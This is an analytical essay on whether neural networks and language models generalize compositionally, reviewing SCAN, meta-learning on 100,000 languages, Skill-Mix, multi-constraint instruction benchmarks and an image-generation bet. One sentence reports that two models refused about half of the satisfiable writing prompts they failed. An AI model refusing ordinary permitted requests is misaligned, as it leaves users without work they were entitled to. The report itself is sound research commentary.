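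### How later systems passed

Bastings and colleagues also found that a good score on SCAN can mean very little. A model can translate a command by moving a pointer through it, translating one piece at a time and counting repetitions, without keeping track of the actions it has already produced. To test this, they removed the connection that feeds the network its previous action. Scores on the "turn left" test rose from 81.1% to 92.0% for one type of network and from 59.1% to 90.8% for another.

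NACS reverses the SCAN task, so the network has to produce a command from a list of actions. This requires memory of what the network has already written, because WALK JUMP can be "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", and the right conjunction depends on which verb came first. On a random split of NACS, the networks with this memory cut scored 51% and 61%, compared with 99.8% for the intact ones, although all of them had scored 100% on a random split of SCAN.

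Bastings and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the simple networks do not use composition "in any interesting way". A network without memory of its own output was bound to fail at NACS, however well it represented the commands, and translating word by word does treat the words as reusable parts. But a person who can follow "jump after walk" can usually also describe someone who walks and then jumps, and a perfect score on SCAN doesn't show that a network has any such ability.

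Other researchers built the missing knowledge into their systems. *Recursive Top-Down Production for Sentence Generation with Latent Trees* (2020) describes a model that can link each input word directly to one output symbol, and this greatly improved results on the "jump" test. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) adds a dictionary that the network learns, and most versions reached 99% on "jump" in at least one run. By then several specialised systems had solved the test. Like Smolensky's tensor products, these systems show that a network can have the right parts when its designer provides a place for them.

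Large language models need no special architecture to solve SCAN, but the first ones to do so were given examples of how to break commands into parts. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues gave a model eight examples of how to split a long command into short ones, and another 14 of how to translate short commands. In an example from *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), the model splits "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It translates the first piece, adds the answer to its prompt and goes on to the next, so each step adds only a little to the one before. The model writes repetitions in Python notation, and a separate script expands them into the full list of actions.

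*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that this method reached 99.7% on SCAN, while chain-of-thought prompting, where the examples show the reasoning step by step, reached 16%. The gap makes it unlikely that the model had memorized SCAN's answers, since memorized answers should have helped with both kinds of prompt. But the researchers supplied much of the structure. SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, so 8 examples are enough to show how to take any command apart, and the script did the long repetitions. The result shows that the model could apply a demonstrated method to new commands, but not that it would have worked out how to break them into parts without a demonstration.

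Without such help, SCAN was still difficult for small language models in 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on SCAN's commands and correct answers. The models scored 18.4% and 11.9% on the length test, no better than the best recurrent network of 2018. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct final answer instead of training it to copy the answer symbol by symbol, raised both scores to about 23%.

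Fu and Liu also looked at wrong answers on two other benchmarks, which involve turning questions into database queries. When models trained by copying answered wrongly, their three-symbol sequences tended to be common in training, even after the researchers excluded any that also appeared in the correct answer. The fragment reading predicts this kind of error. Reinforcement learning weakened the tendency, but it may not have taught the models much new. Given ten attempts at each command in SCAN's length test, one model solved about 24% of the commands after either kind of training. The reward mainly made it choose, on the first attempt, answers it could already produce occasionally.

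### Asking for the rules

All these tests check only answers. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) also asks language models for the rules. The input is a string of four letters, and the output is a grid of 16 cells, each holding a dot or an asterisk. Each letter has two possible values and controls four of the cells. The model gets all 16 possible strings with their grids and has to write a program that describes how the strings produce the grids. Nothing is held out, so it doesn't matter whether the model saw some of the combinations in its earlier training.

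The score depends on how compactly the program describes the data. A program that pairs each of the eight letter values with its four cells needs 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 entries and scores 100. A program that lists every string with its full grid needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 entries and scores 0. Each wrong grid adds 20 entries.

When the first letter controlled the first row, the second letter the second row and so on, o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, scored 96. When each letter controlled four scattered cells, it scored 0.7. Its programs still got nearly every grid right, but they averaged 318 entries, almost as many as a complete list. They resemble a small version of Block's machine, producing correct output from a table that doesn't break commands into parts. The model probably didn't fail because the program was hard to write, since four other models wrote it correctly at least 98%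 of the time when Xu and colleagues told them the rules.

A low score doesn't prove that a model failed to grasp the rules. When a model is given all 16 cases, it can easily write a correct program that just lists them. In another test, the researchers gave models only eight of the cases and asked for the grids of new strings. When each letter controlled a square block of cells, one version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 87% of the grids right, yet scored only 1.9 for its rules. Across models, accuracy on new strings did not correlate significantly with the score for rules. A model can evidently use a regularity that it does not write down, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. These models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

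### A network that practised on 100,000 languages

In 2018, Lake and Baroni suggested that networks might learn to look for rules if they practised on many tasks with similar rules. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reported that this had worked and that it answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Their method, which they call meta-learning for compositionality, is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn.

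The network is a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. It trains on 100,000 episodes, each with a different randomly generated language. Four words in each language stand for colours, and three are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours around them. The network receives a set of study examples and a new instruction as a single input, and has to produce the right sequence of coloured circles. A word can mean "red" in one episode and "repeat three times" in the next, so the network can't rely on memorized meanings and has to infer them from the study examples. After training, the researchers freeze the network's parameters and test it on a new language.

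An episode might include these study examples:

- dax → RED
- wif → GREEN
- lug → BLUE
- zup → YELLOW
- dax fep → RED RED RED
- wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN
- dax kiki lug → BLUE RED

So "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. Further examples show that "kiki" applies last. The new instruction is "wif blicket zup kiki zup fep". The part before "kiki" gives GREEN YELLOW GREEN and the part after it gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW, so after the swap the answer is:

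YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN YELLOW GREEN

"Zup" plays the role that "jump" had in SCAN, because the study examples show it only by itself.

Lake and Baroni tested 25 people on a language with these three functions. The participants could look at 14 study examples while they answered ten new instructions, and 80.7% of their answers were exactly right. The network was right 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers. When they took its most probable answer each time, the best of ten training runs scored 100%. An identical transformer trained only on the 14 study examples got nothing right in any of its ten runs, so the network's success depended on its practice with other languages.

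People and the network also made the same types of error. One was to translate every word as a single circle, even function words like "fep", which accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's. Another was to keep the colours in the order of the words when "kiki" should have swapped them (23.3% and 13.8% of the errors with that function). But Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make such errors. In about 20% of cases, they replaced the correct answer with a word-by-word translation or a misapplied rule to match human accuracy. The training therefore explains most of the similarity in errors, and most of the closeness between the network's accuracy (82.4%) and people's (80.7%).

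A symbolic program that knew the grammar and made the same kinds of error predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. So even a very close match with human behaviour on this task doesn't show whether a system works with rules and symbols.

On SCAN's "jump" test, meta-learning cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22%. To create episodes, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of the verbs, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in another. The network therefore practised "jump" in every position, though with shuffled meanings, so the test no longer requires strong systematicity on Hadley's scale. The error rate was 0.87% on the 18 word tasks of COGS, but 100% on its three structural tasks and on SCAN's length test. According to Lake and Baroni, the method works only when a new episode resembles the episodes in training, even if the particular instruction is new.

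### The retests

Goodale and Mascarenhas looked for failures within the language that Lake and Baroni had used to test people. They took the version of the network whose training examples contained no human-like errors, generated 100 new instructions at random and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 instructions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

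The network could handle instructions of the form "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but it was right only 46% of the time when the first word was "wif" instead of "zup", as in the worked episode above. Another 24% of its answers fit a reading in which "blicket" applies last instead of "kiki", and the remaining 30% fit no reading. Accuracy was 62% when green was the colour that the study examples had shown only by itself, and 16% when it was yellow. Colours are interchangeable in these languages, so a system that handles them as fillers for the same slot should do equally well with all of them.

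Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the study examples might be causing the errors, and that they should shuffle the examples. The suggestion was reasonable because the network had trained on shuffled examples. Shuffling raised accuracy on this form of instruction to 64%, but accuracy still ranged from 41% for yellow to 76% for red. Goodale and Mascarenhas regard the effect of the order as another failure, because the order of the examples doesn't affect what the words mean.

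Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the rule for "fep". In training, rules had always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour within this range, less accurately as the number rose, but it could not learn to produce it nine times or only once. For such rules it could not even copy an answer that was among the study examples. The failure at nine is the least surprising, because the network had never had to produce more than eight circles, and it resembles the failure on SCAN's length test. The failure at one is more serious, because the network often produced single circles as translations of colour words but couldn't learn a function that leaves a colour unchanged. When the researchers trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had been trained on shorter and longer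 rules.

The fragment reading predicts this result if it is applied to a language's rules rather than to phrases. The network can handle new words and new instructions in a language it has never seen, which it could not do by combining stored phrases. But the language has to be close to the ones in training. The network seems to have learned a family of rules and a way to fill them in from examples.

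Lake and Baroni evaluated their network on 200 languages that differed from all the training languages. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, a position paper by Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), reports that, ignoring the names of the words and colours, 179 of the 200 used a set of three functions that had also occurred together in training. The network could have memorized these sets and read only the names from the study examples.

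They then ran the network ten times on each instruction, and it scored 41%, 52% and 54% on the three worst languages. In the worst, it kept confusing a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice", even though the study examples were enough to tell them apart. They seem to have tested the version that had learned to imitate human errors, so I would expect some mistakes, but about 20% of the answers in its training were wrong, far below its 59% error rate on the worst language.

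Woydt and colleagues distinguish between systematic errors, where a system applies a wrong assumption consistently, and erratic errors, which follow no pattern. They argue that a successful meta-learner should make no erratic errors, and that a claim of systematicity requires either examining the network's internal representations or testing it thoroughly out of distribution. Their standard for errors may be too strict for a claim that a network is human-like, because people got almost a fifth of the answers wrong and nobody has shown that all of those errors were systematic.

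Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Lake and Baroni never say why their training should guarantee systematic behaviour, even though the 1988 argument was about why minds are systematic. This objection would stand even if the network had made no errors. Training a network to imitate human answers, errors included, moves even further from explaining why minds are systematic.

Lake and Baroni (2023) offer a partial answer, proposing that people become systematic through practice. They point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine functions and that they get better at learning words as they grow. If this is right, systematicity comes from a history of learning rather than from an architecture. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that GPT-4 managed only 58% on the same task despite having trained on an enormous variety of language. That figure comes from Lake and Baroni's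 own supplementary material, but newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, and the figure can't show what practice can achieve in general.

### What human data would settle

Much of the dispute is about whether the network is like people, but there are no data from people on the decisive instructions. Lake and Baroni's participants answered ten instructions in one type of language. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not share the network's gaps, but admit they haven't tested this.

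The obvious experiment is to give people the same 100 instructions, with the colours assigned at random. An average score would not be enough, because systematicity is a property of individual minds. A group could average 80% because everyone slips occasionally, or because each person has some instructions they can never do. Repeating the instructions with new colours each time would distinguish these cases. If slips are random and happen 19.3% of the time, the chance that someone fails a given instruction four times in a row is 0.193⁴, or about 1 in 720.

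The experiment should also include pairs like the two "zup" instructions. If nearly everyone who can follow one can follow the other, and yellow is no harder than green, then people have something that the network lacks. If people fail on the same 25 instructions as the network, Lake and Baroni's claim to have modelled human behaviour would be stronger, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise that human minds have no such gaps would be in doubt.

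The changed rules are harder to test fairly. Adults could surely learn that "fep" means "repeat four times" after seeing it mean "repeat" two, three and five times in other languages. But they have counted to four since early childhood, whereas the network in that experiment had never practised a rule of that length. A fair comparison would need a kind of rule that is new to both adults and the network.

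Data from children would bear more directly on whether practice explains systematicity. Researchers could teach children of different ages a new verb on its own, then ask them to do it twice, or backwards, or after another action. If the ability first appears with a few familiar combinations and gradually spreads to others, that would favour Lake and Baroni's account. If children who understand "twice" with one verb can immediately use it with any verb they learn, the account would have to explain how so little practice was enough.

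## Language models asked to combine skills and constraints

Researchers don't have a complete list of training examples for large language models, as they did with SCAN. They can still ask for combinations so unusual that the training text probably doesn't contain them, and estimate how improbable each combination is. They can also add parts to a request one at a time and measure how quickly the success rate falls, which requires no knowledge of the training text.

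### Five skills and a topic

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked language models to write short texts that each display several skills. They compiled 101 skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P), and 100 topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and duelling. Every skill appears in Wikipedia, so it must have been in any model's training data. For each prompt, the researchers drew k skills and one topic at random and allowed at most k − 1 sentences.

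One prompt required GPT-4 to write about duelling using self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics and statistical syllogism, which is reasoning from what is true of most cases to a particular one. GPT-4's duellist says his victory is as certain as an object's fall. He considers himself nimble because most renowned duellists are, and he would blame any defeat on an uneven battlefield.

GPT-4 also graded the texts. Each text earned a point for every skill it showed, plus one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. Only full marks counted as a success, and models had three tries at each prompt. With five skills, GPT-4 succeeded on 36% of prompts. Its score fell to 24% when the researchers gave no credit for skills that the text mentioned by name, and to 12% when they also left out the 17 most common skills. Under both restrictions, every other model's score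 had fallen to zero by four skills.

To estimate whether GPT-4 could have copied its answers, Yu and colleagues calculated how often a given combination should occur in training text. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages is:

expected passages = pᵏ × q × L

Here p is the share of passages that display an average skill, q is the share on an average topic, and L is the number of passages. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 look for skills and topics in random three-sentence extracts from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. They estimated that p is at most 0.0144, q at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion, which gives these results:

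| Skills in the prompt | Expected passages per combination | GPT-4's score, strictest rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,000 | 95% |
| 3 | 330 | 66% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

The 84 skills left after the cut can form about 31 million sets of five, or 3 billion combinations once each set has a topic. There are on average 0.07 passages per combination, so at most 7% of the combinations occur. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least two fifths of its successes must have been on new combinations. With six skills, nearly all of them must have been. The scores for up to four skills are not evidence of novelty, because the average combination should already occur several times.

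The result for five skills is fragile. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, and if it were ten times the size of RedPajama, the limit would rise from 7% to 68%, above GPT-4's score. The extracts were also shorter than the answers, which could have four sentences for five skills. If the chance of finding each skill grows in proportion to length, the limit rises by a factor of (4/3)⁵, or about 4, which also puts it above GPT-4's score.

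The result for six skills holds under either change alone, but not under both, which would put the limit at about 21%. The result also rests on the assumption that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Logical fallacies, for example, surely appear together in logic textbooks. Still, to account for GPT-4's score, sets of six skills would have to occur about 80 times as often as they would if skills were independent.

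The score may rest on very few texts. If the researchers obtained the strictest results by filtering their original 100 prompts, only about 32 six-skill prompts would have remained, and 8% of those is two or three texts. The calculation doesn't prove that GPT-4 wrote combinations it had never read, though it probably did write some.

### New texts from old pieces

Yu and colleagues present their result as evidence that GPT-4 goes beyond being a "stochastic parrot", a 2021 label for models that only recombine patterns from their training text. By their definition, a model does so when it correctly uses a combination of skills and topic that was absent from its training. But the fragment reading also allows new combinations of familiar pieces.

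The pieces could be as small as single sentences. When a model has four sentences for five skills, only one sentence has to display two skills, and the others can display one each. By the estimate above, any given pair of skills occurs together on a given topic in about 23,000 training passages. A system could therefore satisfy most of the request by writing one familiar kind of sentence after another, all on the same topic. The text also has to make sense, but the graders were lenient about this, usually awarding that point to more than 90% of texts. Human volunteers tended to give lower marks for it.

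One example, modelled on GPT-4's real answers, begins "If needles were the keys to crafting melodies" and then says what would follow. The task was to use modus ponens, but the text never states that needles are the keys to crafting melodies, so it draws no inference. It looks like modus ponens but lacks the reasoning, which is the kind of mistake that matching familiar patterns would produce.

Skill-Mix also doesn't test whether a model can tell how rearranging the parts of a request changes its meaning, the ability Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about most, because a request for a metaphor and a red herring means the same thing in either order.

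Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) later used the same task in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* to study how models learn to combine skills. They fine-tuned two small models on texts written by GPT-4. Some of these texts combined two or three skills, but only literary and rhetorical ones. They then tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and common-sense reasoning, which the models had practised only one at a time.

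The table shows how often one of the models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, earned full marks on these other skills.

| Further training | One skill | Two skills | Three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% |
| Single skills | 87% | 43% | 5% |
| Singles and pairs | 95% | 75% | 25% |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 96% | 78% | 37% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's score on tasks requiring one skill but barely changed its score on tasks requiring three. However, training on combinations of rhetorical skills helped the model combine logical ones. Like Lake and Baroni's network, which was trained on 100,000 languages, the model seems to have learned something general about combining. Stored combinations of the tested skills can't easily explain this, since the further training contained none.

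Even so, if combining skills added no difficulty, a model that displays single skills 96% of the time should display three together 0.96³ = 88% of the time. It did so 37% of the time. Some of the gap must come from the two-sentence limit, which makes three skills harder to fit in.

### Up to 12 constraints at once

Grading is a weakness of these studies, because a model has to judge whether another model's text contains a red herring. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) uses only constraints that a short program can check. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of constraint. A prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e" and no word longer than eight letters. Vasileva drew between 1 and 12 constraints at random, discarded sets that no text could satisfy, and gave the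 prompts to 15 models.

The average share of individual constraints that the models satisfied fell smoothly as the number of constraints, k, rose:

share satisfied = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added constraint reduces the share to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The share of prompts on which a model satisfied every constraint fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with 12. GPT-5.5, the best model, dropped below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

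Stronger models have appeared since, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so these thresholds are probably out of date. They also depend on the set-up. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva let it write 16,384 tokens (word pieces) instead of 4,096. The relationship between success on the parts and success on the whole is less likely to have changed.

### Are the failures independent?

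Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying them all is roughly the product of the chances of satisfying each one. She found an average correlation of 0.067 between failures on pairs of constraints, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide.

This can't be the full explanation. With eight constraints, the models satisfied 40.7% of them on average. If failures were independent and all models equally good, they would satisfy all eight about 0.08% of the time (0.407⁸). They actually did so 5.7% of the time, about 75 times as often.

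Differences among the models explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5 satisfied 80.2% of constraints in prompts with eight, so if it met each constraint independently at that rate, it would satisfy all eight 17% of the time (0.802⁸). For Grok 4.1, at 40.3%, the same calculation gives 0.07%. The average of these estimates across all 15 models is about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of it.

Differences in difficulty among the constraints would, on their own, make a model less likely to satisfy all of them than its average suggests, so they can't by themselves explain the rest. Suppose a model always satisfied one constraint and never satisfied another. Its average would be 50%, which suggests a 25% chance of satisfying both, but the real chance would be zero. Yu and colleagues used the same mathematics to show that their estimate is highest when all skills are equally common. Differences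 in difficulty could raise the chance of satisfying every constraint only if easy constraints tended to appear together. That is possible, because Vasileva's check for contradictions rejected about 82% of random sets of eight and may have favoured some types of constraint over others.

Most of the remaining four points must come from constraints failing together in the same response. A response with the wrong number of sentences usually also breaks the constraint that the sentences' first letters spell a word. The correlation between the sentence-count and first-letter constraints was 0.50. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal can break most of the constraints at once.

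Gemini 3.1 Pro left out the markers around its final answer in more than half of its responses, so the program scored its working as well as its answer. If each of its responses to prompts with eight constraints had met either all eight or none, its 30.2% success rate on individual constraints would also be its success rate on whole prompts. That would raise the average of the 15 models by two points.

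Vasileva took the median correlation across models, which hides much of this because a few models with strongly linked failures hardly affect a median. Even a weak correlation matters when eight constraints form 28 pairs. If some responses are more likely than others to satisfy each constraint, a correlation of 0.067 can raise the chance of satisfying all eight from 0.08% to about 0.5%.

The same excess appears within a single model. GPT-5.5 satisfied 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six, so if its failures were independent, it would satisfy all six about 40% of the time. It did so at least half the time. "Nearly independent" fits a typical pair of constraints but not a whole prompt.

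### Which reading do the failures favour?

Independent failures seem to support the structured reading only if reliability on each part stays the same as parts are added. If each model had kept its success rate on single constraints, the 15 models would have satisfied all eight constraints about 15% of the time on average, but they did so only 5.7% of the time. The shortfall doesn't refute the structured reading, because the task gets harder as constraints are added. A person who can write exactly 50 words would also find it harder if the sentences had to spell "DREAM".

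Independent failures fit the fragment reading equally well. A model could have one habit for leaving out digits and another for making bulleted lists, and each could fail by itself. Most of these constraints don't change one another's meaning, as "unless" and "only if" do in the warehouse case, so they don't test whether a model can handle parts that interact. Vasileva also didn't measure how common each combination is in training text, so the results can't show whether models succeed less often on combinations further from that text.

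Her experiment with retries is more informative. If failures were random slips, a model that failed once would often succeed on another try. Three models had five attempts at each prompt. Their success rates rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, while independent attempts would have raised them by 51 to 54. The models tended to fail on the same prompts each time, even when they wrote different texts. The models may have had lasting gaps, or those prompts may have been too hard.

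Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. One prompt required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Llama 3.1 405B wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order, which guaranteed a perfect score. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted its sentences, counted the words and made corrections, but two pairs still differed by one word, so it failed. Llama carried out the instruction, but Claude's working is better evidence that a model represented what the instruction required. In another example, 82.4% of the responses that passed the constraint on blocks of computer code contained empty blocks, which would be unlikely to satisfy a person who asked for code.

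Vasileva also gave the models contradictory instructions, such as avoiding a letter and including words that contain it. The models nearly always included the words and ignored the ban on the letter, even with up to six other constraints in the prompt. This is a little closer to evidence about which goal a model pursues, because it can't follow both instructions. But including a listed word is much easier than avoiding a letter throughout a text, so the models may have included the words because it was easier, not because they gave that instruction priority.

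### When the arrangement matters

Reordering Vasileva's constraints doesn't change the request. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) introduces Ordered CommonGen, a benchmark in which order does matter. It gives a model four words, such as "dog", "catch", "frisbee" and "throw", and asks for a sentence that uses them in the given order. The researchers tested all 24 possible orders for each of 192 word sets. "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it" follows the order above. If "throw" comes first, the model needs something like "She would throw her dog a frisbee so he could catch it".

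The best of 36 models, Llama 3.1 405B, used 98.9% of the words on average but got all four in the right order only 74.4% of the time. Without the phrase "in the specified order", it got the order right 19.0% of the time, so the phrase clearly changed what it did. A model that ignored order would be right at most once in 24 tries, or about 4%. The phrase had a much smaller effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 19.6% to 23.4%.

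Some models also gave the same sentence for different orders. GPT-3.5 averaged only about 18 different sentences for the 24 orders of a set. A sentence that uses each word once can match only one order, so most of the repeats had to be wrong. Sakai and colleagues found that models favoured certain orders, as the fragment reading predicts. An unusual order may also force an awkward sentence. A model trained to write naturally then has two conflicting goals, and it sometimes writes a natural sentence instead of using the order the user requested.

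These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The gap between using the four words and arranging them is still useful, because a test that checked only for the words would have found almost nothing wrong with the best model.

### Requests as points in a space

A model can also do what someone asks but change other things too. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues measured this in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2026) by having models rewrite texts and scoring each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The four scores place each text at a point in four-dimensional space, and a request is a movement from the original text to a target. Any movement at right angles to the request is a side effect.

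Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.3 for formality, and a user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. Its distance from the target is:

√(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32

The model went three quarters of the way in the requested direction, but also raised formality by 0.3, which nobody asked for. The study measures side effects as the sideways movement divided by the total movement:

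0.3 ÷ √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.71

Llama 3.3 70B, the best model in the main comparison, had a median of 0.718 on this measure. It typically changed a text about as much in ways that weren't requested as in the way that was. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects were only slightly smaller.

In ordinary writing, difficult texts tend to be formal. When researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder without mentioning formality, the texts usually became more formal too. This could be a reasonable guess about what the user wants, but that explanation is less convincing when the request mentions both attributes and sets them against each other, as in "harder to read but less formal". The median distance from the target was 0.535 for such requests, compared with 0.404 for requests that followed the usual pairing. The model could change both difficulty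 and formality, but did worse when it had to move them in opposite directions, as the fragment reading predicts.

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on requests to change either difficulty or formality. On these requests, the average distance from the target fell from 0.300 to 0.119. On requests to change both, the difference in side effects between unusual and usual pairings fell from 0.114 to 0.005, which the researchers interpret as better independent control of the two attributes.

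But the gap closed mainly because side effects on the easier, usual pairings rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Those on unusual pairings barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317. One possible reason for the rise is that the untrained model sometimes returned the text unchanged, which causes no side effects, and training stopped it from doing so.

### Easy questions, four at a time

A system with a structured understanding of a question should still answer it correctly when the wording or layout changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly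 on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%.

Random errors alone would produce most of this drop. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly, with its errors scattered at random, will get four in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the variations were especially confusing. It still matters to anyone who relies on a model repeatedly, because a 3% chance of error on one question becomes a more than 11% chance of at least one error in four.

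As with people's average scores in Lake and Baroni's experiment, a family score can't show whether the errors are occasional slips or lasting gaps. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, so most were not failures to combine parts. For example, one question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, which requires finding the words, counting to the third letter and naming its colour. A model could understand this request perfectly and still misread the sign. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text.

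## Pictures of combinations never seen together

Horses and astronauts are common in pictures, but a horse riding an astronaut is rare. An image generator can draw each one perfectly and still get the scene wrong, because the same words in a different order describe an astronaut riding a horse. It has to bind each thing to its role, with the horse as the rider and the astronaut as the mount. It also has to bind features to objects, so that a prompt for a red cat and a blue dog doesn't produce a blue cat and a red dog.

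In 2022, image generators were bad at drawing combinations they had never seen. Surge AI, a company that hires people to evaluate AI models, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a red cat sitting on a blue dog beside a purple lake, with a black pig flying in the sky. None of the pictures had a blue dog, only one had a red cat, and in two the cat sat on the pig. Surge AI compared the model to a bag of words, which records the words in a sentence but not their arrangement. Adding Smolensky's vectors without binding them also loses the arrangement.

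A generator with this flaw can still draw an astronaut riding a horse, because that is the usual way to arrange the two. Only requests for unusual arrangements test whether it can bind objects to their roles.

### A bet on five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted in June 2022 that ordinary progress would soon fix such errors. A commenter called Vitor replied that the models lacked an internal model of the world, and that fixing this might be as hard as building a general AI. They bet $100 on five prompts:

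- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman carries a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

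On 1 June 2025, the best available model would generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts had at least one image correct in every detail.

Alexander claimed victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right, although the prompts had to use robots because Imagen would not draw people. Surge AI then showed the images to ten raters, and only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly over whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited.

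| Date | Model | Prompts right | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that the writer Gwern, who judged the bet, agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern accepted the basketball as red because the whole image had a yellow tint.

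The terms of the bet favoured Alexander. A model that draws each prompt correctly only one time in ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which would give him a 77% chance of winning. But GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try. A model with one-in-ten accuracy would do that only once in 100,000 times, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

Alexander took the result to show that pattern-matching and understanding differ only in degree. Models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and we call it understanding once the patterns are as deep as the ones people can match. He also reported that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and guessed that models would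 overcome the problem by drawing part of a picture, checking the prompt and continuing.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus conceded the bet but denied that the model had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on pictures made to match them. He asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters in a row: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed all four times. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

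Marcus is right that success on five public prompts can't establish a general ability, but his example is weak evidence against one. The scene has about 12 requirements, counting the characters, their oddities and their order. A model that met each requirement 90% of the time would meet all 12 only 28% of the time (0.9¹²), and would fail four times in a row about 27% of the time. Marcus says the errors were similar on each try, which suggests a lasting gap, but the gap may not be in binding. In the first picture, the bear had two heads instead of three and the bicycle had one wheel instead of none. The model added a head to the right animal and removed a wheel from the right object, but got both counts wrong.

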